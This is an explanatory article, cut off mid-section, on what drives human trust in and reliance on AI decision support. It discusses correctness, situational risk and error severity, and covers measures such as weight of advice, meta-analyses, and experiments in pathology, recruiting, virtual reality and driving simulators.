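# Human trust in AI advice: the effects of correctness, risk and the severity of errors

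## What trust in advice means and how it is measured

Decision support is software that recommends an answer or an action while a person makes the final decision. Doctors, drivers and programmers use it. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied what makes people trust it. They disagree about whether trust depends most on how often the advice is right, how much is at stake, or how bad the system's mistakes have been.

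A pathologist might have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. If the pathologist estimates 20% and software shows 40%, the pathologist can accept the software's figure, keep the original estimate, choose a number in between, or count the cells, which is more accurate but takes far longer.

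*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had 28 pathology staff make estimates for 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with a working AI model's predictions on the screen. On average the advice helped, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time pressure. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, a participant who had been on the correct side of the 25% line switched to the wrong side when the AI's prediction was also wrong. In 29 others, the advice corrected a wrong answer. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation in a task on which pathologists often disagree.

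### Trust and reliance

"Trusting" the software could mean what the pathologist thinks of it or what the pathologist does with the 40. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), use the first sense. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Under this definition, the pathologist can trust the software only if it might be wrong and a wrong answer could do harm.

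Reliance is behaviour, such as following the advice, delegating the decision to the system, or skipping a check. Lee and See connect it to trust using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts a system but has no time to switch it on, or finds that doing so isn't worth the effort. A busy person may also follow advice they have little trust in, because it saves work.

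The other common definition comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argue that this willingness depends on how trusting a person is in general and on three judgements about the other party: ability (competence in the matter at hand), benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). The person then compares their trust with the risk they see, and acts only if the trust is greater. The outcome influences the three judgements next time.

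Mayer and colleagues were writing about people and limited their definition to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. Ability applies easily to software, but benevolence and integrity apply less easily. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, interpret benevolence as alignment with the user's goals or ethical standards, and integrity as perceived legitimacy or institutional backing.

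The two definitions conflict less than they seem to. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the example of a driver who says the navigation system is good at finding a way through rush hour, and then stays on the usual road. The driver's opinion of the system is trust in Lee and See's sense. Willingness to take the suggested route is trust in the sense of Mayer and colleagues, and it comes from weighing that opinion against the risks of the journey. The opinion is usually called trust attitude, and the act of taking the route is called reliance. In a review of only six studies, Fike and colleagues found that trust attitude and reliance don't always change together.

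### Correctness, situational risk and violation severity

The 40% on the pathologist's screen is correct if it falls on the right side of the 25% line. The software's reliability, or hit rate, is the share of its advice that is correct over a few hundred images. The model that Rosbach and colleagues used was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Situational risk is the probability and severity of harm when the pathologist uses the advice, before anything has gone wrong. If the true figure is below 25% but the pathologist reports 40%, the laboratory runs a genetic test on too little tumour DNA. The test may then give a false negative, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The same image in a training exercise carries none of this risk, even though the software and its hit rate are the same.

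Violation severity concerns a mistake that has already happened, which researchers call a trust violation. For example, the software might have shown 40 where the truth was 20, and a patient spent two months on the wrong drug. Or it might have shown 27 where the truth was 24, and a colleague caught the mistake before the laboratory started work. Each is one wrong answer, so the software's hit rate is the same after either, but the harm is very different. If severity matters in its own right, the pathologist's trust will differ too. Trust violations also include choices that the user objects to, even when the system got no fact wrong.

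People easily confuse situational risk with violation severity. Both concern harm, and engineers calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its severity. The two also tend to rise together. For example, changing an experiment's cover story from film recommendations to cancer diagnosis raises the stakes and also makes every mistake worse. If trust then falls after an error, either the higher risk or the more severe error could explain it.

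Risk and the severity of an error affect trust at different times. Risk is present before the person decides. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, it is a threshold that trust must exceed, and their definition excludes anything to do with the particular party on whom the person depends. An error comes after the decision and changes what the person thinks of the system. High risk can therefore discourage people from using a system that has never made an error, while a severe error can lower trust only if somebody finds out about it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs a trivial error in a high-stakes setting and a comparatively serious error in a low-stakes one.

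### The advice-taking experiment

Many of the field's numbers come from one experimental design, the judge-advisor system. A participant (the "judge") gives an estimate, sees advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

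If the pathologist first estimates 20, is advised 40 and settles on 30, the weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. Staying at 20 gives 0 and adopting the 40 gives 1. Moving away from the advice to 15 gives −0.25, and going past it to 45 gives 1.25.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice was good. The usual benchmark is 50%, because averaging two independent, well-meant estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each. By that standard people mostly give advice too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. The participants were often reacting to a label such as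 "expert" or "novice" rather than to seeing an adviser succeed or fail.

The pathology staff came closer to the benchmark. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the AI's prediction and the person's own earlier estimate. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the earlier estimate 0.55. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the two are close. A pathologist who starts at 39, sees 40 and ends at 42 scores 3, though the shift means almost nothing. Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this may hide how strongly advice influences people. One alternative divides the size of the person's shift by that shift plus the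 remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. The pathologist who moved away from the advice, from 20 to 15, would score 0.17, as if they had taken a little of it.

The average weight can also hide differences between people. It is 0.5 if half the group ignores the advice and half adopts it fully, and also if everyone moves halfway toward the advice. A weight of 0.5 may be too high or too low, depending on how good the advice was.

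### Switching, delegation, verification and ratings

Many decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to prescribe a drug. Researchers study these using the switch fraction, the share of cases in which a person changes their first answer to match the AI's. They may also use the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment with both measures, in which participants made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AIs. The agreement fraction is the weaker measure because, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, it doesn't distinguish people who followed the advice from people who thought the same anyway. The switch fraction does, but it requires people to give an answer before they see the advice, which users outside the laboratory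 seldom do.

Delegation is a blunter measure of whether the person hands the decision over altogether. Verification is whether they check the advice against other evidence before acting on it, such as by opening a cited source or recounting the cells. It can expose a problem that the other measures miss. Someone who accepts ten correct answers without checking any has a perfect score, but would probably have accepted an incorrect answer too.

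Rating scales measure trust as an attitude. People typically choose a number to answer a question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" Wisniewski and colleagues caution that many questionnaires mix such questions with others about the user's understanding of the system, which may contribute to trust but is not trust itself. They add that a change of opinion too small to affect a rating can still change a yes-or-no decision.

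These measures work best when there is one recommendation, one decision and a known right answer, which is rarely the case in conversations with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chatbot's reply may be partly right or may argue for both options, and that its influence builds up over many turns. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text the user keeps in the final version and whether the user got what they wanted. In 2025 they found few studies of reliance on language models, and these mostly asked people to judge whether a statement was true or false, so the laboratory evidence is firmer for single recommendations than for long exchanges.

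### Calibration and its failures

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's real reliability. Someone who treats a system as almost infallible when it is right 70% of the time trusts it too much, which Lee and See call overtrust. Trusting a system less than its reliability warrants is distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how precisely trust tracks differences in what the system can do. The pathology staff showed some resolution, since they gave poor predictions less weight than good ones, but the poor ones still influenced their estimates.

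Overreliance is the behavior of following advice that one should have rejected or checked, whatever one feels about the system. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Automation bias is the tendency to treat an automated suggestion as if it could not be wrong and to stop looking for other evidence. It leads people to act on bad advice and to miss problems that the system fails to flag. The 38 overturned estimates that Rosbach and colleagues counted are errors of the first kind. Their 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher.

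Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. The term dates from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Other experiments have found the reverse, called algorithm appreciation, and Aydin and Malle note in *Dissociated Responses to AI* that the literature contains evidence for both.

### Comparing the size of effects

One experiment measures trust on a seven-point scale and another counts switches, so comparing their results requires a common measure. One such measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). In the pathology experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.30 without the AI and 3.64 with it. The standard deviation was about 0.6, so *d* was roughly 0.55. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.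 When the same people take part in both conditions, researchers often divide by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead, which gives 0.66 for the same data.

Partial eta squared suits experiments that vary several factors at once. It excludes the variation in the results that the other factors account for and gives the share of the remainder associated with one factor, from 0 to 1. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one. The figures in Rosbach and colleagues' paper put the effect of AI advice on accuracy at about 0.07. Because each factor's share is of a different remainder, the shares for several factors don't add up to a whole.

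The measured effects of correctness and risk depend on how much the experimenter varies each one. A study that cuts a system's accuracy from 95% to 55%, but raises risk with only one sentence of cover story, will probably find that correctness matters a great deal and risk hardly at all. A study that compares 90% with 85% accuracy and puts participants' own money at stake might well find the opposite.

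## The view that correctness matters most

People consult a decision support system because it might be right where they would be wrong. So the obvious theory of trust is that people trust a system that is usually right, lose trust in one that is often wrong, and pay much less attention to anything else about it.

Decision theory gives this view some support. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program disagree. The program has a probability *p* of being right and the doctor a probability *q*. A correct diagnosis brings a benefit *G*, and an incorrect one does harm *L*. On average, following the program is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and ignoring it is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*. The difference is (*p* − *q*)(*G* + *L*). Higher stakes make *G* + *L* larger but don't change the sign of the difference. The doctor should therefore follow the program whenever it is more likely to be right, however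 serious the possible illness.

This assumes that the program's mistakes do no more harm than the doctor's and that the doctor can't check the answer. If a further test could settle the question, the doctor should order it when the possible harm outweighs the cost of the test. The stakes can therefore affect whether to check an answer even when they don't affect which answer to choose. The argument is also about what people should do, which may differ from what they actually do.

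### Meta-analyses of trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) is an early meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others into an average effect. It started from 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, of which ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental comparisons. The strongest influence on trust was the robot's performance, which included its reliability, failures and false alarms. Performance had an average correlation with trust of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.11 for the environment, 0.09 for characteristics of the person, and 0.03 for the robot's other attributes, such as its personality. In experiments, better performance raised trust by a Cohen's *d* of 0.71, which is a fairly large effect.

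That 0.71 comes from only two experiments. Hancock and colleagues also left out studies of decision aids because, unlike robots, these aids don't move around or act on the physical world. Their figures therefore apply only indirectly to advice. They had too few studies to separate the effects of the task from those of teamwork, and they give no figure for risk. Nearly all the studies measured trust with a rating taken once, after the interaction.

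Hancock and other colleagues updated the robot analysis in 2021. The same year, Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and Hancock published a separate meta-analysis of trust in AI, using 65 articles. Reliability again predicted trust, but so did several factors unrelated to how well an AI performs. In *Trust in AI* (2021), which presented the AI results that July, Hancock described reliability as still critical but called the rigorous research "threadbare" and said the effects of context were among the least studied topics.

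The literature had grown a good deal by the time of the next analysis. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 120 studies from 104 articles, in a search that ended in April 2023. These are some of the average correlations with trust, corrected for measurement error:

| Factor | Studies | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
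|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | 8 | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Favourable attitude to technology | 8 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Social influence | 9 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 23 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Human-like qualities | 27 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Transparency | 66 | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Performance | 68 | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Risk of the task | 18 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |

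Performance ranks well above risk, which fits the view that correctness matters most. But it ranks below several other factors, including social influence (whether people who matter to the user think the user should adopt the AI). The table has no row for violation severity. The risk category includes the expected harm from errors, but not people's reactions to an error that has already done harm.

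A defender of the view could reply that the performance category is a poor measure of correctness, because Yu included ease of use in it. Perceived ability is arguably a better measure, and it has the highest correlation in the table. But the same person usually rates both a system's ability and their trust in it, and someone who likes the system will probably rate it highly on both, however often it is right.

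Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how well the system performs. In the 29 experimental studies, the correlation between performance and trust was 0.15, compared with 0.36 in the 38 studies that measured both without controlling performance. A correlation of 0.15 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.3, less than half of what Hancock and colleagues found for robots. The correlation was also lower for behaviour (0.14) than for trust attitudes (0.28). Formal tests did not confirm either difference, so both could be partly due to chance. Overall, the experiments in this meta-analysis support a modest average effect of performance, with a lot of variation between studies.

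### Experiments on reliability

Effects are larger when an experiment makes the system's errors frequent and easy to see. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked 193 people to plan 120 missions for uncrewed vehicles. On each mission, software called the Recommender proposed one of two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Participants accepted the proposal or chose the other vehicle, then learned whether the software had been right. It was right on 65% of missions for about half of the participants and on 90% for the rest.

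Average trust was 2.30 out of 5 with the less reliable software (65%) and 3.14 with the more reliable software (90%). The difference has a *d* of about 1.2 and a partial eta squared of 0.26, both well above the usual thresholds for a large effect. People also decided faster with the 90% system, taking 14.3 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 17.2. However, the instructions may explain part of the difference in trust. The experimenters described the 65% system as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% system as "highly reliable", so the two groups had different expectations before they saw any advice.

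Overall, Gegoff and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people accepted wrong advice from the more and less reliable software. But among the half of participants whose display showed how the software had calculated its scores, people rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the 65% reliable system and only 65% of those from the 90% reliable system. The researchers had expected the extra detail to help people catch errors. They suspect that people with the more reliable software didn't look closely at the detail, though they did not track where anyone looked. They also describe an earlier simulation with swarms of vehicles, in which raising reliability from 70% to 90% increased trust, acceptance without checking, and acceptance of wrong advice.

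Accepting a larger share of a system's wrong advice can still be reasonable if its advice is better overall. Suppose that every error by the Recommender had produced a wrong recommendation. Over 100 missions, the 65% system would make 35 wrong recommendations, and people with the detailed display would accept about eight of them. The 90% system would make ten, and they would accept three or four. The numbers in the experiment were lower because some errors left the recommendation unchanged, but the example shows why many theorists think it sensible to check a reliable system less often. Checking less often is most dangerous when a single missed error could cause a disaster.

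Across four studies in Yu's meta-analysis, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse at the task, with a correlation of −0.38. The studies come from only two papers. In one paper, participants planned meals with an AI that was sometimes wrong, and those who trusted it more followed more of its wrong predictions.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students sort shapes into circles and ellipses as fast as they could, with feedback after every answer. The students worked one session alone, one with suggestions from an aid that was right 82% of the time, and one with suggestions from an aid that was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. They were slower with the 50% aid than they were alone. The 82% aid made no clear difference to their speed.

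Zhang and colleagues then mixed aids of different reliability at random within a session. This time, performance depended less on the aid's reliability and more on whether each suggestion was right. An aid's reliability can only influence people who can learn it, which is harder when the source of the advice keeps changing. The experiment measured speed and accuracy rather than trust, so it supports the view only indirectly.

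The first experiment may also understate overreliance. Zhang and colleagues dropped four of the 36 students because they gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the 82% aid was wrong about a difficult shape. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task. But there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer on those trials matched the aid's suggestion. Someone who relied heavily on the aid would have produced the same results.

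### When the user has to spot the error

Outside the laboratory, people seldom receive immediate feedback, so they have to judge the advice from the case in front of them. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied this with job applications. In August and September 2022, 218 people, about 40% of whom had some recruiting experience, read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. An algorithm scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%, and the participants then gave their own score.

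Six graduate students in organisational psychology had rated the applicants beforehand, and their ratings served as the correct answers, which were 50%, 60% or 70% depending on the applicant. The algorithm's score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. The researchers chose such a large error after a pilot study of what people would notice, so the experiment can't show how people respond to small errors. Each participant saw the accurate scores in one block and the inaccurate scores in another, in random order.

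Accuracy affected all three outcomes that Hunsicker and colleagues measured. Trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones (*d* of about 0.6). Perceived trustworthiness, measured as the system's competence, fell less, from 2.89 to 2.71. They measured behaviour as the distance between the algorithm's score and the participant's, which was 14.7 points when the algorithm was accurate and 26.9 when it was not. The test statistic implies a partial eta squared of about 0.53, a very large effect. The 0.03 printed in the paper appears to be a misprint.

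The behavioural result probably exaggerates the change in reliance. A score that is much too low is further from any sensible rating, so even someone who ignored the algorithm would end up further from its inaccurate scores. Participants did not ignore it, since lower scores led them to rate applicants lower. Hunsicker and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. Participants also moved almost 15 points away from correct scores, which made their own ratings worse.

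The study's main contribution is to explain how an error reduces trust. After each applicant, participants rated how far they agreed that the algorithm had "returned a value that I expected". Disagreement counted as an expectation violation. On a five-point scale, accurate scores reduced these violations by 0.62 points, and each additional point of violation went with 0.72 points less trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.45, which is the whole effect of accuracy on trust. Violated expectations also accounted for the whole effect on perceived competence, but for only 5.3 points of the 12.3-point effect on behaviour. Anchoring may explain much of the rest, since a number can influence a rating whether or not it is surprising.

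This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment. Participants rated their trust and their surprise at the same time, so the data can't show which came first. The researchers had also planned, before collecting the data, to analyze perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, but they changed the analysis while writing the paper.

Participants had only the CV to judge by, so they could notice only that the algorithm's score differed from their own opinion of the applicant. If the explanation is right, a correct score that surprised them might also have reduced their trust in the algorithm. Hunsicker and colleagues accept that an AI can be right to contradict its user, but they did not test that case, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of a wrong score from the effect of a surprising one.

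Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered each score. When a score was inaccurate, its chart contained errors that a careful reader could have found. For example, one chart counted an applicant's above-average grades and fluent English against them. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to expose the mistakes. The charts made no clear difference when the scores were accurate. They also raised people's average rating of how well they understood the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. The effect on behaviour comes from an exploratory analysis, but it resembles the result with Gegoff and colleagues' detailed display, where more information about the advice did not lead people to reject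 more of the wrong recommendations.

### Stated and observed accuracy

A hospital that buys diagnostic software first learns its stated accuracy, which comes from the supplier's tests. The staff later learn its observed accuracy, which is the share of correct answers they see with their own patients. The two often differ, because the hospital's patients may be unlike the people in the tests.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach separated the effects of stated and observed accuracy in experiments published in 2019, in which members of the public made predictions with the help of a machine learning model. They measured trust by ratings and by how often people changed a prediction to match the model's. Stated and observed accuracy both affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change with the accuracy people observed. A supplier's claim can therefore increase trust at first, but that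 trust can still change once people have used the system.

Experience with an aid does not completely erase the effect of what people were told about its reliability. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, who set up a simulated warehouse with an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. They told some participants that it was 60% reliable, some 75% and some 90%. After using it, the people who had heard 60% or the accurate 75% thought it less reliable than it was. Those who had heard the exaggerated 90% judged it more accurately.

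One explanation for such underestimates is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they notice and remember the failures. Zhang and colleagues also review earlier research which found that an error on an easy task damages trust more than an error on a difficult one. A user who sees a program miss an obvious tumour may reasonably wonder what else it will miss. Two systems with the same hit rate can therefore earn different amounts of trust, depending on which cases they get wrong.

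People may also make the opposite mistake and stop monitoring a system that has been right for a long time, so they miss it when the system becomes less reliable. Both errors are failures of calibration. They don't refute the view that people care most about correctness, since someone can care about it and still misjudge it. But they mean a designer who raises a system's accuracy from 85% to 90% can't count on users noticing.

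### How much the comparison proves

Researchers have studied performance far more than risk, which makes the estimate of its average effect in a meta-analysis more certain, but not larger. In Yu's data, similarity between the user and the AI correlated with trust at 0.46, almost twice the 0.24 for performance. But only four studies had measured similarity, and the confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 1.25, so the result was not statistically significant. The performance result came from 68 studies and was clearly significant. Violation severity, which the analysis did not include, could have a larger effect than either.

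The differences in accuracy were also large. Gegoff and colleagues compared 65% with 90% reliability, and Hunsicker and colleagues picked errors big enough for people to notice, so it would be unfair to compare either result with the effect of a mild manipulation of risk.

Another objection is that people want more from a system than correct answers. In a review of research on trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues argue that trust concerns morality as well as performance. A manager might stop trusting a recruitment algorithm that predicts job performance accurately if it uses information the manager thinks is unfair to consider.

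A lack of studies is a less likely explanation for the weak result for risk. Yu's 18 studies of risk included 10,779 participants, enough to rule out an average correlation as large as the one for performance. The average was near zero, but Yu estimated that the true correlation ranges from about −0.23 to 0.29 in most settings, so higher risk may go with less trust in some settings and more in others. The correlation was 0.02 in 14 online studies but 0.59 in three studies that people attended in person, which means that trust in those three was higher where the risk was higher. They had only 220 participants in total, so the figure could easily change with more data. Still, most of the research on risk has used participants who read about a dangerous situation on a web page and had little to lose by trusting the wrong advice.

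## The view that the risk of the situation matters most

Following a film recommendation takes little trust, because a viewer who dislikes the film can turn it off. Both common definitions of trust include vulnerability, so a person with nothing to lose isn't trusting the system, however highly they rate their trust in it. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) reviewed the main theories and likewise concluded that trust between people and machines is necessary only where there is a risk, or where someone believes there is.

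If the risk of the situation matters most, it may also determine whether anything else about a system affects what people do. Someone who distrusts an aid in a laboratory may follow it anyway, because checking is tedious and a mistake has no consequences for them. If they had something to lose, the same distrust should make them check. Chancey and colleagues (2017) found this pattern. Trust ratings helped to explain whether people complied with an aid, but only when poor performance had negative consequences.

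This argument shows at most that some risk is necessary. Fire needs oxygen, but differences in oxygen seldom explain why one house burns down and the one next door doesn't. Once people have something to lose, the AI's reliability might account for all the remaining differences in trust. The view that risk matters most therefore needs evidence that more risk changes what people think or do.

### The checking rule

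Higher stakes don't change which of two answers is more likely to be right, but they can make it worth finding out. Suppose that a system has reliability *r*, acting on a wrong answer costs *C*, a check costs *k*, and a check catches a wrong answer with probability *d*. Someone who never checks loses (1 − *r*)*C* per answer on average. Someone who always checks pays *k* each time, and loses *C* only when a wrong answer slips through, for an average of *k* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*C*. Checking is cheaper when

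(1 − *r*) × *C* × *d* > *k*

Suppose a system is right 92% of the time, and a check costs $1 and always catches an error. If an error costs $10, a check saves 0.08 × $10 = $0.80 on average, less than the check costs, so the person should accept the answer. If an error costs $100, a check saves $8 on average, so the person should check. The two choices break even when an error costs $12.50.

In both cases, the person believes the system is right 92% of the time. They could give it the same trust rating twice and still accept its answer in one case and check it in the other. A study that collects only ratings would miss this effect of risk, which may partly explain why Yu's meta-analysis found almost no average correlation between risk and trust.

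The average saving from a check depends on reliability as well as on the cost of an error. These figures again assume that checks catch every error:

| Reliability | Error costs 10 | Error costs 100 | Error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 92% | 0.8 | 8 | 80 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Doubling the error rate has the same effect as doubling the harm from an error, so the formula gives risk and correctness equal weight. But risk varies much more. The error rate falls by a factor of 3.5 between the 65% and 90% reliable software that Gegoff and colleagues compared, while a missed tumour does many thousands of times more harm than a dull film. Correctness still matters when the risk is fixed. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs faces the same risk with either, so it can only compare their reliability. And if users knew that a system was always right, they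 would have no reason to check it, however risky the situation.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how thoroughly to check an AI's output. A shallow check finds the obvious errors, while a deeper one involves recalculating the result or asking an expert. The model also includes the cost of redoing the task after finding an error, which makes checking somewhat less attractive. In one example, checking to depth *s* costs *s* + *s*²/2, where *s* runs from 0 (no check) to 1 (a full check). Suppose a check of depth *s* catches a share *s* of the errors and redoing the task costs nothing. At 92% reliability, the best depth is then zero until an error costs 12.5, and rises steadily to a full check when an error costs 25. Higher stakes should therefore make checks more thorough as well as more frequent.

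This reasoning assumes that a person knows how likely the AI is to be wrong and how serious an error would be, and has an effective way to check its advice. If checks rarely catch errors, even very high stakes may give little reason to check.

### Checking advice at 70 metres

Because experimenters can't put people in real danger to see whether they check advice more, Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023) used virtual reality. Their 65 participants played technicians on another planet who had to walk out of a capsule along a ramp to restart equipment. The ramp was 0.5 metres above the ground in half of the trials and 70 metres above it in the rest. Six kinds of atmosphere could damage the ramp, and each required a different protective coating. If a participant chose the wrong coating, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who didn't get back to the capsule in time fell for 1.5 seconds.

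Participants could identify the atmosphere by taking up to four readings at a control panel, with help from an automated aid. For 34 of them, the aid named the atmosphere and the coating to use. For the other 31, it only narrowed six harmful atmospheres down to three, so they had to take readings to identify the right one. Both versions were always correct, but the participants didn't know that. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable and that, for their own safety, they should always verify its diagnosis.

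People rated the ramp as more dangerous at 70 metres than at half a metre (partial eta squared 0.51). Their trust ratings were about the same at both heights, on an 11-item questionnaire and on a simple scale from 0 to 100%. But those with a full recommendation took a larger share of the necessary readings at 70 metres, while those with the partial aid, who needed the readings anyway, took about the same share at both heights. These effects on readings were medium-sized, with a partial eta squared of 0.10 for height overall and 0.06 for the difference between the groups in how they responded to height.

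As the aid kept giving correct advice, trust ratings rose, and people with a full recommendation checked it less and less. Checking fell much less at 70 metres. The checking rule predicts this, since checks become less worthwhile as people grow more confident that the aid is reliable, but can still be worthwhile when an error would have serious consequences.

People still skipped checks when the risk was high. Even at 70 metres, those with a full recommendation took fewer readings than the other group (*d* = 0.69, compared with 0.94 at half a metre). Participants also got used to the height and rated it less risky by the end, so the effect of risk might fade in a job that someone does every day. Hoesterey and Onnasch excluded three people who never verified the aid. This probably made the average effect look a little larger, because the height evidently made no difference to those three.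 Because the aid never made a mistake, the experiment can't show how risk changes people's response to one.

### Low and high risk in a driving simulator

Risk had a much larger effect on ratings in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025). The experiment was on conditional driving automation, in which the car drives itself some of the time. The driver may do something else while it does, but must take over when the car asks and must notice certain faults. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving made three trips of about 15 minutes along the same motorway in a simulator, and could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove.

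The first trip was sunny and smooth. On the second, it rained heavily, visibility was poor, and the experimenters told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove. (Everyone received full pay.) The car also swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. Eight times per trip, the experimenters asked participants over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 to 7.

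| Average per trip | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

The difference in trust is very large (*d* of about 1.8), and the effects on takeovers (1.1) and on watching the road (0.7) are also sizeable. Here people's ratings and behaviour changed together, unlike in the virtual reality experiment.

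The main problem with the experiment is that the swerves make the automation look less reliable, so someone who thinks correctness matters most could cite the same result as support. Rain and pay are part of the situation, but a swerve is something the car does, and a driver who sees one learns how well the car steers. Ebinger and colleagues included the swerves because they suggest that an accident is more likely, which fits the engineering definition of risk. The swerves probably increased both situational risk and relational risk, which is the risk of depending on a particular system. Stuck and colleagues, who separate the two, report that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust.

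The high-risk trip also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this would, if anything, hide the effect they found, because trust usually grows as people use a system. That is a fair reply about familiarity, but a small swerve may also look worse after a perfectly smooth trip than it would have at the start. The experimenters had also told participants that each trip used a different version of the automation. Drivers who felt the car swerve could reasonably conclude that the second version was worse and give less weight to their good experience with the first.

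The third trip suggests how much the swerves could have contributed. It had no added risk from rain or pay, but the car twice swerved right into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the trip for half of the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early swerve and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the early group, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising over the next few ratings. Drivers watched the road more when the car swerved but soon went back to the video.

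Average trust on the high-risk trip was 34% lower than on the low-risk one, about the same as the fall after these failures. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a difference between whole trips and the second is an immediate reaction. Still, the car's errors alone could lower trust by about that much. To measure the effect of the rain and the pay, a study would need a trip with bad weather and no steering errors.

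### Earlier experiments on risk

Older studies disagree on whether risk makes people rely on automation more or less. Two found less reliance when the risk was greater. Perkins and colleagues (2010) asked people to plan routes with an automated adviser, and people relied on it less when the cover story described greater driving hazards. Ezer, Fisk and Rogers (2008) found that people relied less on a decision aid when wrong decisions had worse consequences. Both results fit the checking rule if people used their own judgement to check the advice.

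Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, seemed to find the reverse. Forty participants used an automated map and advice from a person to choose routes for a military convoy at three levels of risk of attack. At high risk they followed the person less, which suggests that they relied on the map more. But when asked which source they intended to rely on, they gave similar answers at every level of risk.

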